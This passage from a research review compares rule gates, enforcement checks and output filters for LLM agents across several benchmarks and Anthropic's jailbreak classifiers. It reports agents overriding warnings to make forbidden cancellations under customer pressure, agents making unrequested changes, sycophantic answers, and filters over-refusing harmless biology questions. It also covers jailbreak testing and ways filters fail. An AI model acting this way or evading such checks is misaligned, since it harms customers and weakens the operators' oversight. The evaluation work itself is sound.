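| How the rules reached the model | Original wording | Reworded requests |
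|---|---|---|
| Written gate | 41% | 50% |
| Written gate and checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Directive gate | 92% | 58% |
| Enforcement gate | 100% | 78% |

The matcher's accuracy fell only from 100% to 97.6%, but one error is enough to fail an episode. With 19 requests to match in each episode, the matcher makes nearly one error for every two episodes.

Nearly all the errors came from one phrase. A rewritten request used "the major equipment acquisition" for the step listed in the plan as "place the main equipment order", and the matcher picked a neighbouring step. If that step was finished, the program returned a message that the work was already done. The model followed the message, and the equipment order never went out. With only the written gate, Qwen3-235B interpreted the same phrase correctly. The directive gate's strength had been that the model followed its messages, but here this made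 the model act on the matcher's error.

When a request fit two steps equally well, the model should have asked which one the user meant. The matcher returned no step for these requests, so the program gave no instruction. The enforcement gate checks only whether a step is allowed, not whether the user wanted it, so it let through whichever eligible step the model chose. Qwen3-235B booked something in 32 of 111 such cases with the enforcement gate and in 31 of 111 with only the written gate.

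Errors in the gate's records do similar damage. The researchers randomly corrupted the records by marking unfinished steps as done, marking finished steps as unfinished, or deleting prerequisites. With the enforcement gate, the strict success rate fell from 98% to 72% when episodes averaged about 0.8 errors, to 41% at about 2, and to 6% at about 6.5.

In all 12 episodes where the only error was an unfinished step marked as done, the model never completed that step and the episode failed, while all 16 episodes where the only error was a deleted prerequisite succeeded. Most of the harm came from the model following a false instruction while the gate refused nothing. The log of accepted bookings was intact, and rebuilding the list of finished steps from it would have restored the right decision at 409 of the 417 points where corruption had changed it.

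The gates also contained some errors that had not been introduced deliberately. Across ten sets of runs with the enforcement gate, Qwen3-235B omitted 68 steps that it should have performed. In 35 of those cases, the gate's record wrongly showed the step as blocked. Typically, the model that built the record had left a completion code blank or kept a cancelled step in a list of prerequisites. A simple consistency check that needs no answer key flagged every episode in which this happened. A developer could run the check before the work begins and, if the record fails, use instructions without refusals instead.

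### A benchmark where the rule needs judgement

A record of finished steps is little help when the hard part is noticing when to act. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test of this ability, in which people work through a simulated week and have to remember errands. In each of 80 short scenes, the model chooses an everyday activity and selects any errands that are due. One errand might be due when a neighbour appears in the scene, another at 21:00, and another when an appointment slot opens in an online portal. The model sees the clock and the portal only if it checks them.

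The score is

Set-F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of due errands the model selects, *FP* the number it selects when they are not due, and *FN* the number of due errands it leaves out. A model that selects everything at every scene scores badly, and so does one that selects nothing.

Zhang and colleagues built versions of their checklist and gates for this test, with two kinds of enforcement. One blocked any errand that the matcher had not marked as due. The other did not use the matcher's result and blocked only errands already recorded as done or cancelled. The scores are averages over four runs of the same simulated week.

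| How the errands reached the model | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| No gate or record | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist of errands and their conditions | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive gate | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Enforcement of the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Enforcement of the record only | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The checklist, which had been so weak on the procurement projects, was the best option for Qwen3-235B and tied for best for Qwen3.6-35B. It showed the model the condition for each errand, which cut Qwen3-235B's false alarms from about eight per run to one. But it did not prompt the model to look at the hidden sources, and the model still missed all 15 errands that depended on a source other than the clock.

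Enforcing the matcher's judgement lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score from 0.63 to 0.55 because the matcher recognised only 37% of the errands that were due. The gate refused 21.5 selections per run on average, and 16.8 of those were correct selections. Its gate precision, the share of its refusals that were correct, was therefore only 22%. With Qwen3-235B, the same gate refused fewer than two selections per run, so it did less harm. However, when the matcher wrongly reported that an errand was due, the model usually selected it, and the gate approved the selection because it relied on the same wrong judgement.

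A gate that enforces a model's guess will be no more reliable than that guess. When enforcement no longer depended on the guess, Qwen3.6-35B's score recovered to 0.66, slightly above its score with no gate. The remaining false blocks came from confusing one errand with another.

### What the three models can show

Within each model, the comparison is strong evidence because every condition used the same episodes, the scoring was mechanical, and most of the main differences were far too large to be due to chance. For Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.6-35B without reasoning, we can be confident that per-turn instructions reduced errors on these projects.

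Generalising to other models is much harder. Two of the three models tested belong to the same family, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning needed no gate once the prompt stated the rule. By the calculation in the previous section, even three clear successes from unrelated models would be consistent with a gate helping only 37% of models. The results also suggest reasons why the effect should vary, such as differences in how well models follow instructions and how often they break a rule unaided. In the same authors' airline test, one gate helped Qwen3-235B but made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B.

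Studies with more models find variation that a sample of three could easily miss. *AgentLTL* tested its milder, overridable block on seven models. Five followed procedures better with it, and two strong models did slightly worse. A random sample of three of those seven would have a 29% chance of including only models that improved, which would make the block look as if it always worked.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compared a written policy with an external check at the moment of the tool call, also on seven models. The policy required agents to pause when they lacked information or permission. Adding it to the prompt cut GPT-4o's completion rate on authorised tasks from 79% to 4%, but raised GPT-5.4-mini's from 71% to 79%. With the external check, all seven models avoided between 87.5% and 91% of the hazardous actions and completed between 75% and 92% of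 the authorised tasks. There were only 24 authorised tasks, so the completion rates are rough. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the procurement projects, where scores varied widely with written rules and much less with enforcement.

Reminders had similarly varied effects on Liu and Gabriel's own benchmark, where eight models could switch on periodic prompts to check the hidden sources. The option raised Qwen3-8B's score from 42% to 72% and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's from 79% to 77%. These were single runs of one simulated week, so the small drop may be noise, but Qwen3-8B's large gain did not carry over to all the other models.

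The two project domains differ mainly in vocabulary. The software-release projects have the same kinds of prerequisites, the same number of traps and the same scoring as the other projects. They show that the results don't depend on words like "vendor" and "invoice", but not what would happen with spending limits, deadlines or conflicting instructions, none of which Zhang and colleagues tested.

The scripted user is probably the most favourable part of the design. It is a single cooperative customer who never argues, and in the main runs it uses phrases that the matcher recognises. Filler messages bypass the matcher, so the design doesn't test whether it would mistake small talk for a request. When a model reworded the user's messages, the enforcement gate's result fell from 100% to 78%, and real users will surely vary their wording more than that one model did.

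## Benchmark experiments on gates that block tool calls

Zhang and colleagues designed both the procurement projects and the gates they tested on them. The airline tasks in τ²-bench are a more independent test, because other researchers wrote the policy, the simulated customers and the scoring. Two groups have added enforcement gates to these tasks and run four models on the full set. The success rate rose by 10 to 15 percentage points for three models and barely changed for the fourth, which rarely attempted a tool call the gate could block.

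### Tools that carry out forbidden changes

Barres, Dong and colleagues released τ²-bench in 2025 as the successor to τ-bench. Its airline domain has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read the database and six that change it. A second language model plays the customer from a written scenario. When the conversation ends, the benchmark checks whether the database matches the state a correct solution would have left.

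The tools that change the database are *permissive*, meaning that they check whether a booking exists but not whether the policy allows the change. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of failures by gpt-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, were silent, which means the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. Not all of these failures broke a rule, since booking the wrong flight also returns no error. In either case, the operator sees no errors in the transcript and has no reason to run the task again.

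### Four gates and three comparisons

Each of Reddy and colleagues' gates checks a proposed call against the database, then allows or rejects it. The gate calls no model, changes nothing and reads only records that the agent could have looked up itself.

| Gate | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancelling a booking against the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flown segments |
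| Baggage allowance | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers on a booking |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent has not looked up in this session |

The harness runs the gates in order and stops at the first rejection. The gates *fail open*, meaning the harness lets the call through if a gate crashes.

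Reddy and colleagues deleted rejected calls from the log before scoring. The benchmark replays the agent's calls on a fresh database that has no gates, so a cancellation that the gate had stopped would otherwise have gone through in the replay.

They then ran every task several times with and without the gates.

| Model | Runs per condition | Without gates | With gates | Change in points (95% interval) |
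|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | +12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | +12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | +10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The repeat gave almost the same result, so the gpt-4o-mini finding does not depend on particular runs. Its interval is no narrower despite three times as many runs, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks, with none held out. They call the gpt-5.2 result suggestive because it has not been replicated and its interval nearly reaches zero.

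The gates also made gpt-4o-mini more consistent, raising the share of tasks it succeeded at in all five runs from 8% to 26%.

### Where the gain comes from

A gate that blocks nothing in a run can't have changed that run. If the gates caused the improvement, it should therefore appear mainly in tasks where they fired. For gpt-4o-mini, it did:

| Tasks | Without gates | With gates | Change in points |
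|---|---|---|---|
| 26 tasks where a gate fired | 18 of 130 runs (13.8%) | 43 of 130 (33.1%) | +19.2 |
| 24 tasks where no gate fired | 56 of 120 runs (46.7%) | 62 of 120 (51.7%) | +5.0 (not significant) |

Weighting each change by its share of the tasks recovers the total:

(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points.

That is 25 plus 6 extra successful runs, or 31 out of 250. The 6 may be chance, and may also come partly from how the tasks were split. A task counts as "no gate fired" if the agent happened to attempt no violation in its five gated runs, but the agent may have attempted violations in the ungated runs of the same task.

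The contrast was sharper for gpt-5.2, whose success rate rose by 33.3 points on the 18 tasks where a gate fired and fell by 2.5 points on the other 32. It still did worse with the gates than without them on three of the 18.

A good example of what a gate can add is a task in which the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 solved this task in all 16 runs with the gates, and at most once in 16 without them. A firmer instruction would probably not help, because the model already has the rule but is using the wrong booking time. The gate takes the booking time from the database.

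The gain depends heavily on the tasks tested. On eight tasks chosen because they had many such violations, the gain in the same gpt-4o-mini runs was 30 points. A company whose customers rarely ask for forbidden changes would probably gain much less than 12 points.

### How often the gates were right

Reddy and colleagues checked each blocked call against the benchmark's reference solution and counted the block as correct if the solution also avoided that call. The audit covered the four gates and a fifth, on changes to basic economy bookings, which they had left out of the main set. The last column gives the change in success when they removed one gate from the set of five.

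| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Precision | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. It is ordinary code with no randomness, which makes its mistakes consistent but doesn't prevent them. Together, the four gates in the main set were right in 242 of 302 blocks (80%), so a gate suite can raise success even when one block in five is an error.

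Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. All 161 of its blocks were correct, which makes this plausible, but the last column supports it only weakly. Removing the gate lowered success by only 2 points, less than expected if it were responsible for a 12-point gain. Removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points even though all its blocks were correct, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise.

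### Benchmarks where there is little to catch

Gates should add little where the tools already enforce the rules, and they can still block valid calls. Reddy and colleagues tested gates on τ²-bench's retail domain, where the cancellation tool itself rejects orders that are no longer pending. Across eight tasks, agents succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without the gates and 37 of 64 with them. The drop is not statistically significant, and much of it came from a bug that made one gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

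The second control was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of whether models call functions correctly. The gate never fired in 200 tasks, and the success rate was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. A gate that never fires can't lower success, so the gap roughly indicates how much results vary between runs.

Even when tools are permissive, a gate that checks eligibility may not help. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B made changes outside the reference solution in 54% of 114 runs. The rules allowed all of these changes, such as switching on roaming, but nobody had requested them, so such a gate would have let them all through.

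Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark on which their gates should help and found none. The closest was WorkBench, a set of office tasks with permissive tools, but its tasks seldom lead agents to break a rule, and only one of five trial gates fired. All the positive results for this kind of gate therefore come from tasks set at one fictional airline.

### A second airline test, with rules compiled by a model

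For their airline gate, Zhang and colleagues had a language model turn the policy into 16 rules in a single call, and ordinary code then checked each database change against those rules. Qwen3-235B, without reasoning, ran all 50 tasks twice in each of four conditions, always with the policy in the system prompt. A run counts as *wrongful* if the agent made any change that is not in the reference solution.

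| What happened at the tool call | Success | Wrongful runs | Rule-breaking changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Tool results showed what the rules allowed | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| A warning blocked the call once, but repeating it worked | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Enforcement gate | 54% | 35% | 0 |

The enforcement gate raised success by 15 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 26. Showing the agent what the rules allowed did nearly as well, and the three interventions are too close to rank on success. Reddy and colleagues' gates return a reason with each rejection, which leaves open how much of the improvement came from the information and how much from the block. In Zhang and colleagues' test, information accounts for much of the gain in success, but only the enforcement gate reduced violations to zero.

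When the gate only issued a warning that the agent could override, Qwen3-235B received 30 warnings and made eight forbidden changes by repeating the call, usually after the simulated customer had pressed it. In one case it wrote that "since a verbal assurance was made by a colleague", it would cancel as a goodwill gesture.

Even with the enforcement gate, 35% of runs made wrongful changes. The compiled rules permitted all of these changes, but some had the wrong details, such as the wrong flight or payment method, and others were not needed for the task.

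The gate made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which ran each task four times. Success rose from 73.0% to 75.5%, but the interval for the change ran from −4.5 to +10.0 points. Wrongful runs fell from 28.5% to 26.0%. Most of this model's errors were wrong details inside eligible calls, and only 7 of its 200 ungated runs contained a violation that the rules could catch.

Zhang and colleagues measured the same rate for two more models by applying the rules to transcripts of ungated runs. The rate was 24% for gpt-4.1-mini, the same as for Qwen3-235B, and 3% for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the three Qwen models. Size is therefore a poor guide to how often a model attempts forbidden changes. Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance to test the gate on Qwen3.5-9B only if its rate reached 15%, so they did not run that test.

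Combining the two groups' results shows that the attempt rate is only part of the story:

| Model | Runs with at least one block | Net extra successes with the gate | Extra successes per blocked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 83 of 250 | 31 | 0.37 |
| gpt-5.2 | 43 of 250 | 26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 of 100 | 15 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 10 of 200 | 5 | too few blocks to say |

gpt-5.2 ran into the gates about half as often as gpt-4o-mini but gained nearly as much. The simplest explanation is that it recovers better after a refusal, which is the *c* in the success formula. The ratios are rough, because the groups used different gates and different simulated customers, and some of the extra successes came from runs with no block. Still, they suggest that a more capable model could benefit from a gate even if it needs the gate less often.

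The compiled rules blocked none of the 49 database changes in the reference solutions, but Zhang and colleagues had earlier checked the rules against those solutions and adjusted two rules. One adjustment removed the ban on cancelling partly flown trips, because some reference solutions break it. *NOMOS* and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* both keep that ban, as the written policy requires. When a model compiled the policy again under the original settings, the new rules blocked 10 of the 49 correct changes, mostly because they were stricter about basic economy bookings. A company has no reference solutions for its own customers' requests, so it would need to test each compiled gate on cases it has worked out by hand.

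### Asking the customer before each change

Wrong details are hard to catch from the database, but the customer may notice them. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a gate where, before any call that changes the database, a helper model restates the call in plain words and asks the customer to confirm it. Such calls make up only 14% to 18% of an agent's steps, so most of the conversation is uninterrupted. The helper also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and trims old material from the conversation.

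This gate is less strict than it sounds because the agent's next action runs without a further check once the customer has answered, so a "no" stops the action only if the agent complies. The gate also checks what the customer wants, which may differ from what the policy allows. For example, a customer trying to cancel an ineligible booking will confirm the cancellation.

Cuadron and colleagues justify the focus on database changes with a regression. The odds of success fell by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and domain, for each change more or fewer than in the reference solution, compared with 1% to 19% for each lookup. Some of this difference follows from the scoring, since an extra lookup, unlike an extra change, can't alter the final database.

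The full system was tested on Qwen3-235B with reasoning, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, using the original and error-corrected versions of the airline and retail tasks. The success rate rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the other two, it fell by amounts small enough to be noise, from 77.1% to 76.5% for GPT-5 on the original retail tasks and from 82.3% to 81.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the corrected retail tasks.

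A separate test on Qwen3-235B isolated the confirmation step. On the corrected airline tasks, confirmation alone raised success from 58.0% to 68.7%, reminders alone raised it to 68.0%, and the two together raised it to 78.7%. On the corrected retail tasks, confirmation alone raised success from 66.9% to 80.5%, but adding reminders lowered it to 77.7%. Confirmation therefore helped in retail, although Reddy and colleagues' gates did not. The two findings are compatible because retail tools already reject many forbidden changes but accept a permitted exchange for the wrong item, which the customer can object to when asked to confirm.

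Results on these tasks depend partly on whether errors in the tasks have been corrected. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that mistakes in the original airline tasks capped scores at about 70%. For example, one reference solution issued a $150 certificate that the policy did not allow. Their system raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but only 3.1 on the corrected ones. Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set, so these mistakes affect their results less.

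### Safety rules for robots and code

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) measured how much gates hinder harmless tasks. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. One rule triggers when a robot is about to pour a liquid, checks whether the target can safely get wet, and stops the robot if not. The robot can therefore water a houseplant but cannot pour water on a laptop.

The rules cut the share of hazardous instructions that the robot agent carried out from as much as 79%, depending on the type of hazard, to zero in all ten categories. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a modest loss compared with the benefit of preventing fires and electric shocks. The gate could not have raised this score, because safe household tasks contain no violations to block.

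Wang and colleagues' rules also flagged some harmless programs. When the researchers gave risky instructions to a coding agent, the rules flagged 333 of its programs for a person to inspect. The inspectors judged 58 of these, about one in six, to be harmless and let them run. When OpenAI's o1 model, rather than the researchers, wrote the rules for the robot, one rule banned all pouring. Wang and colleagues used only one agent in each domain, so their results don't show whether the rules interfere with safe tasks more for some models than for others.

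### Returning an error or ending the run

The seven-model test in *AgentLTL* also included a stricter block, which ended a run after three violations of the same rule. The test's artificial tasks require the agent to call arithmetic tools with names like "tool_a" in a prescribed order. Each model made 360 runs without a gate, 360 with the overridable block and 360 with the stricter one. The table gives average compliance, meaning the weighted share of the procedure's rules that a run satisfied.

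| Model | No gate | Overridable block | Strict block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9% | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9% | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5% | 82.3% | 73.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 72.4% |

The strict block lowered compliance for three of the seven models and led to lower compliance than the overridable block for six. Stricter enforcement reduced compliance because many of the rules require the agent to make a call, which it never does if the run ends early. The overridable block gave the agent an error message and a chance to correct itself. Agents rarely insisted on the blocked call, so allowing overrides did little harm here.

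This is mainly an argument against ending runs, since an enforcement gate can refuse every forbidden call and still let the agent continue, as both airline gates did. The timing of a stop also matters. *AgentLTL* warns that halting a real transaction halfway can leave the system in an inconsistent state. For example, an agent that is shut down after cancelling a customer's old flight but before booking the new one leaves the customer without a flight, even though it broke no cancellation rule.

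## Tests of filters that block or return a finished answer

An output filter checks the model's answer, so it acts later than the airline gates. Suppose a customer asks about a non-refundable fare and the model drafts "Your refund will arrive in five days". The harness checks the draft before the customer sees it, and sends it if it passes. If it fails, the harness can send a stock refusal instead, or return the draft to the model with the reason and request a new version, which should go through the same check. The developer also has to choose how many attempts to allow and what the customer sees if they all fail.

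Chat products usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so some filters check the unfinished text repeatedly and cut it off if it fails a check. By then the user may have read the opening sentences.

Blocking an answer changes only what the user receives. Returning it to the model for a rewrite makes the model write something different, but its next first draft may be just as bad. A study that counts only the answers users receive can't show whether the model has stopped writing bad first drafts.

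### Fixed checks and verdicts from a second model

A fixed check is ordinary code that looks for something definite, such as a question mark, a banned phrase or a required format. It always gives the same result for the same text, and anyone can read the rule. But it checks only the form of an answer, not its meaning. A ban on the word "refund", meant to stop a model from promising refunds, would miss "you won't be out of pocket" and block "this fare does not qualify for a refund".

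Developers therefore often use a second model to judge the answer. The outcome is still binary, but the judgement behind it is a matter of degree. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter from Anthropic in which a second model scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the harness stops the answer when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, a draft scoring 0.49 would go out and one scoring 0.51 would not, although their scores are nearly the same. The same problem arises when the second model writes only "pass" or "veto", but it is harder to notice without a visible score.

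### A question mark as a gate

In an experiment by Nakatsu and Wang (2026), described in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, a fixed gate rejected any sales message without a question mark. Three agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each drafted a message to an executive at an investment fund and then voted for the best draft. Another call to the same model, the Monitor, reviewed the winning draft against the vendor's rules and could revise it before it reached the gate. If the gate rejected the message, the model was shown the error and rewrote the message, for up to three attempts.

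The executive was a program that granted a meeting if a message contained certain kinds of phrase. Claude Haiku 4.5 worded the executive's replies but was not used to make the decision, so no model's judgment affected the score.

The gate checked 63 messages and rejected 11, and the model fixed all 11 on the second attempt. However, the required format was a poor test of the vendor's rule. The vendor wanted each message to open with a question about the executive's workload, but the gate would have accepted any pitch that ended with "Shall we talk?" The harness also shortened messages to a character limit after the gate had checked them, which cut the ending from 16 of the 58 messages that the agents wrote during these conversations. If a message's only question came at the end, the harness would have removed the question the gate required.

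Nakatsu and Wang ran six conditions five times each. The last three used a harder scenario, in which the executive demanded that the agents follow a link to a confidentiality agreement, even though their rules forbade this.

| Scenario | Condition | Meetings granted |
|---|---|---|
| First | Agents alone | 0 of 5 |
| First | Vendor's rules and a model that sets strategy | 1 of 5 |
| First | The same, with the Monitor and format gate | 2 of 5 |
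| Second | All of the above, no recovery step | 0 of 5 |
| Second | Recovery message by the model, with a fixed text as backup | 5 of 5 |
| Second | Fixed recovery message | 5 of 5 |

The rise from one meeting to two does not show whether the gate had any effect. Nakatsu and Wang added the Monitor and the gate together, and five runs are too few to detect such a difference. In both successful runs, the Monitor found no violations and the gate rejected nothing.

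The recovery step had a much larger effect. When a program detected that the conversation was stuck, it deleted the agents' copy of the conversation and sent one last message. In one condition Gemini wrote this message, and a fixed check looked for the phrases the executive required. All five of Gemini's messages failed this check, so the harness sent a message the developers had written in advance to satisfy the executive's published rules. The five meetings in that condition therefore came from replacing the model's output entirely.

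The Monitor had approved four of the five messages that the word check rejected. Nakatsu and Wang suggest that a judge built from the same model as the writer shares its blind spots. That may be true, but the Monitor was also at a disadvantage because its instructions didn't list every phrase the check required. Some of the rejections may also have been false blocks, since the check accepted fewer phrases than the executive (three patterns instead of eight for one requirement, five instead of seven for another). The researchers kept no copies of the rejected messages, so this can't be verified.

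The system's design assumes that developers can swap its models freely, but Nakatsu and Wang state that they tested only one such change. For the October runs, they replaced the small Llama model that had worded the executive's replies in May 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5. They also changed some prompts, so they cannot separate the two effects. All 30 October runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the agents, so these runs measure the gate's effect on only one model.

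### A critic that vetoes flattery

Models tend to agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *The Silicon Mirror* (Shah, 2026) tested a system meant to stop it, using 437 scenarios from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In each scenario, a user asserts a misconception and presses the point over three turns.

The system first searches the conversation for signs of pressure, such as pleading or appeals to authority, and turns them into a risk score between 0 and 1. The score determines which instructions and background material the model receives. The model then drafts an answer, and a separate model call, the critic, checks whether the draft accepts the user's false claim. If it does, the critic can veto the draft and trigger a rewrite, but only when the risk score is above 0.7.

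The veto is less strict than it sounds. After two vetoes, the algorithm sends the second rewrite to the user without checking it again.

| Flattering answers out of 437 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42 (9.6%) | 201 (46.0%) |
| Instruction to be truthful | 9 (2.1%) | 37 (8.5%) |
| Full system | 6 (1.4%) | 62 (14.2%) |

Both models gave far fewer flattering answers with the full system, but on Gemini the critic never vetoed anything. The risk scores stayed around 0.36, too low to activate it, so the whole fall from 46.0% to 14.2% came from Gemini writing better first drafts rather than from vetoes. The most likely cause is the system's default instructions, which ask for gentle correction of errors. A plain instruction to be truthful worked even better.

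It is harder to tell how much the veto contributed for Claude, because Shah did not run the system without the critic or report how many drafts the critic vetoed. The full system produced three fewer flattering answers than the plain instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate check of the risk detector, the score rose high enough to activate the veto in 7 of 100 TruthfulQA scenarios and in none of 200 scenarios from two other datasets. At the TruthfulQA rate, the critic could have acted in about 31 of Claude's 437 conversations.

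The figure of 31 may itself be too high. Shah attributes Gemini's low risk scores to a detector developed on conversations with Claude. This is puzzling because the detector checks mainly for pressure in the user's messages, and both models were tested on the same scenarios. If Claude's scores were similarly low, the critic had almost nothing to act on in the Claude tests either.

The scoring adds more uncertainty. Each model judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. An answer counted as flattering if it agreed with the false claim, hedged on a clear fact, gave irrelevant exceptions too much weight, or opened with so much approval that it softened the correction. A factually correct answer could therefore fail on tone alone. Part of the gap between 9.6% and 46.0% may also come from Gemini judging itself more harshly.

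Shah had Gemini judge some of Claude's answers, and the two judges agreed on 149 of 150. Agreement was likely to be high because flattering answers were rare. Claude's judge flagged only 57 of 1,311 answers across the three conditions, so a second judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with it about 96% of the time. No person checked the verdicts. The paper also reports one failure of the full system on Claude in one place and six in another.

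### Anthropic's classifiers

The largest tests of output filters concern *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers, one to screen requests and one to screen answers as the model writes them. They call these constitutional classifiers because the training examples come from a written list of permitted subjects, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as describing how to purify a restricted chemical.

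The first version was too strict to be usable. When 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by it, none obtained all ten. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, had much smaller drawbacks. Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and compute use rose by 23.7%. When Anthropic opened the system to the public for a week, 339 participants got past at least one of its eight questions. Four got past all eight, one of them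 with a method that Anthropic judged to work in general.

Most of the protection may come from screening requests before the model answers. On a sample of prompts from the first test, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone, 2% after the researchers added the request filter, and 0.5% after they added the output filter. The output filter stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the request filter, but these were a small share of the total. Sharma and colleagues don't give a result for the output filter alone, and it might have caught many of the attacks that the request filter stopped.

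Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. They then cut its cost by screening all traffic with something cheaper first. In the final system, a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, scores every conversation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two scores are then combined:

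final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the test questions.

| Design | Model protected | Added computing (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
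| One classifier for both | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence for a large saving in computing is convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1%. The gain in security is less certain. At the oldest design's rate, attackers would find an average of about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but there is about a 12% chance that they would find one or none. The payments to attackers and the questions also changed between tests.

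Anthropic also reports that the final system refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original, based on a rate of 0.05% compared with the 0.38% from 2025. The reduction is about 32% when the final system is compared with the rebuilt version of the older design in the table, which refused 0.073%. Two of the intermediate designs refused fewer harmless requests than the final one.

Both papers test their filters only on Anthropic's Claude models. A classifier that reads only text could in principle screen any model's answers, but the probe uses one model's internal activity, so a developer would have to train a new probe for each model.

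The classifiers also leave the protected model unchanged. In the 2025 test, Claude's own training stopped only 14% of the jailbreak prompts, and the rest of the improvement came from the software around it. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but they behave very differently on cybersecurity questions because Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

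### The cost of false blocks

The rate of false blocks depends heavily on the forbidden subjects and the threshold, so a refusal rate of 0.05% does not mean the problem is solved. Sharma and colleagues' improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when it covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. An average over all users also doesn't show which users are refused more often. Even with the narrower version, the increase in refusals was more noticeable for harmless questions about chemistry.

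Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and at launch they blocked almost all questions about biology. In Anthropic's own products, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests. Developers who used Fable 5 directly received a refusal unless they had switched on the same fallback.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how a filter affected the results of independent tests. The firm Vals AI scored the system in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The system scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure, which moved it from 2nd place to 94th. The filter must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. The same change in scoring lowered the system's result on Vals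 AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a company that looked only at that index would miss how severely the filter limits the system's usefulness to biologists.

This drawback came mostly from screening requests, since a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. For agents, the switch could also come mid-task. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the filters intervened in about 35% of cases. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through harmless work.

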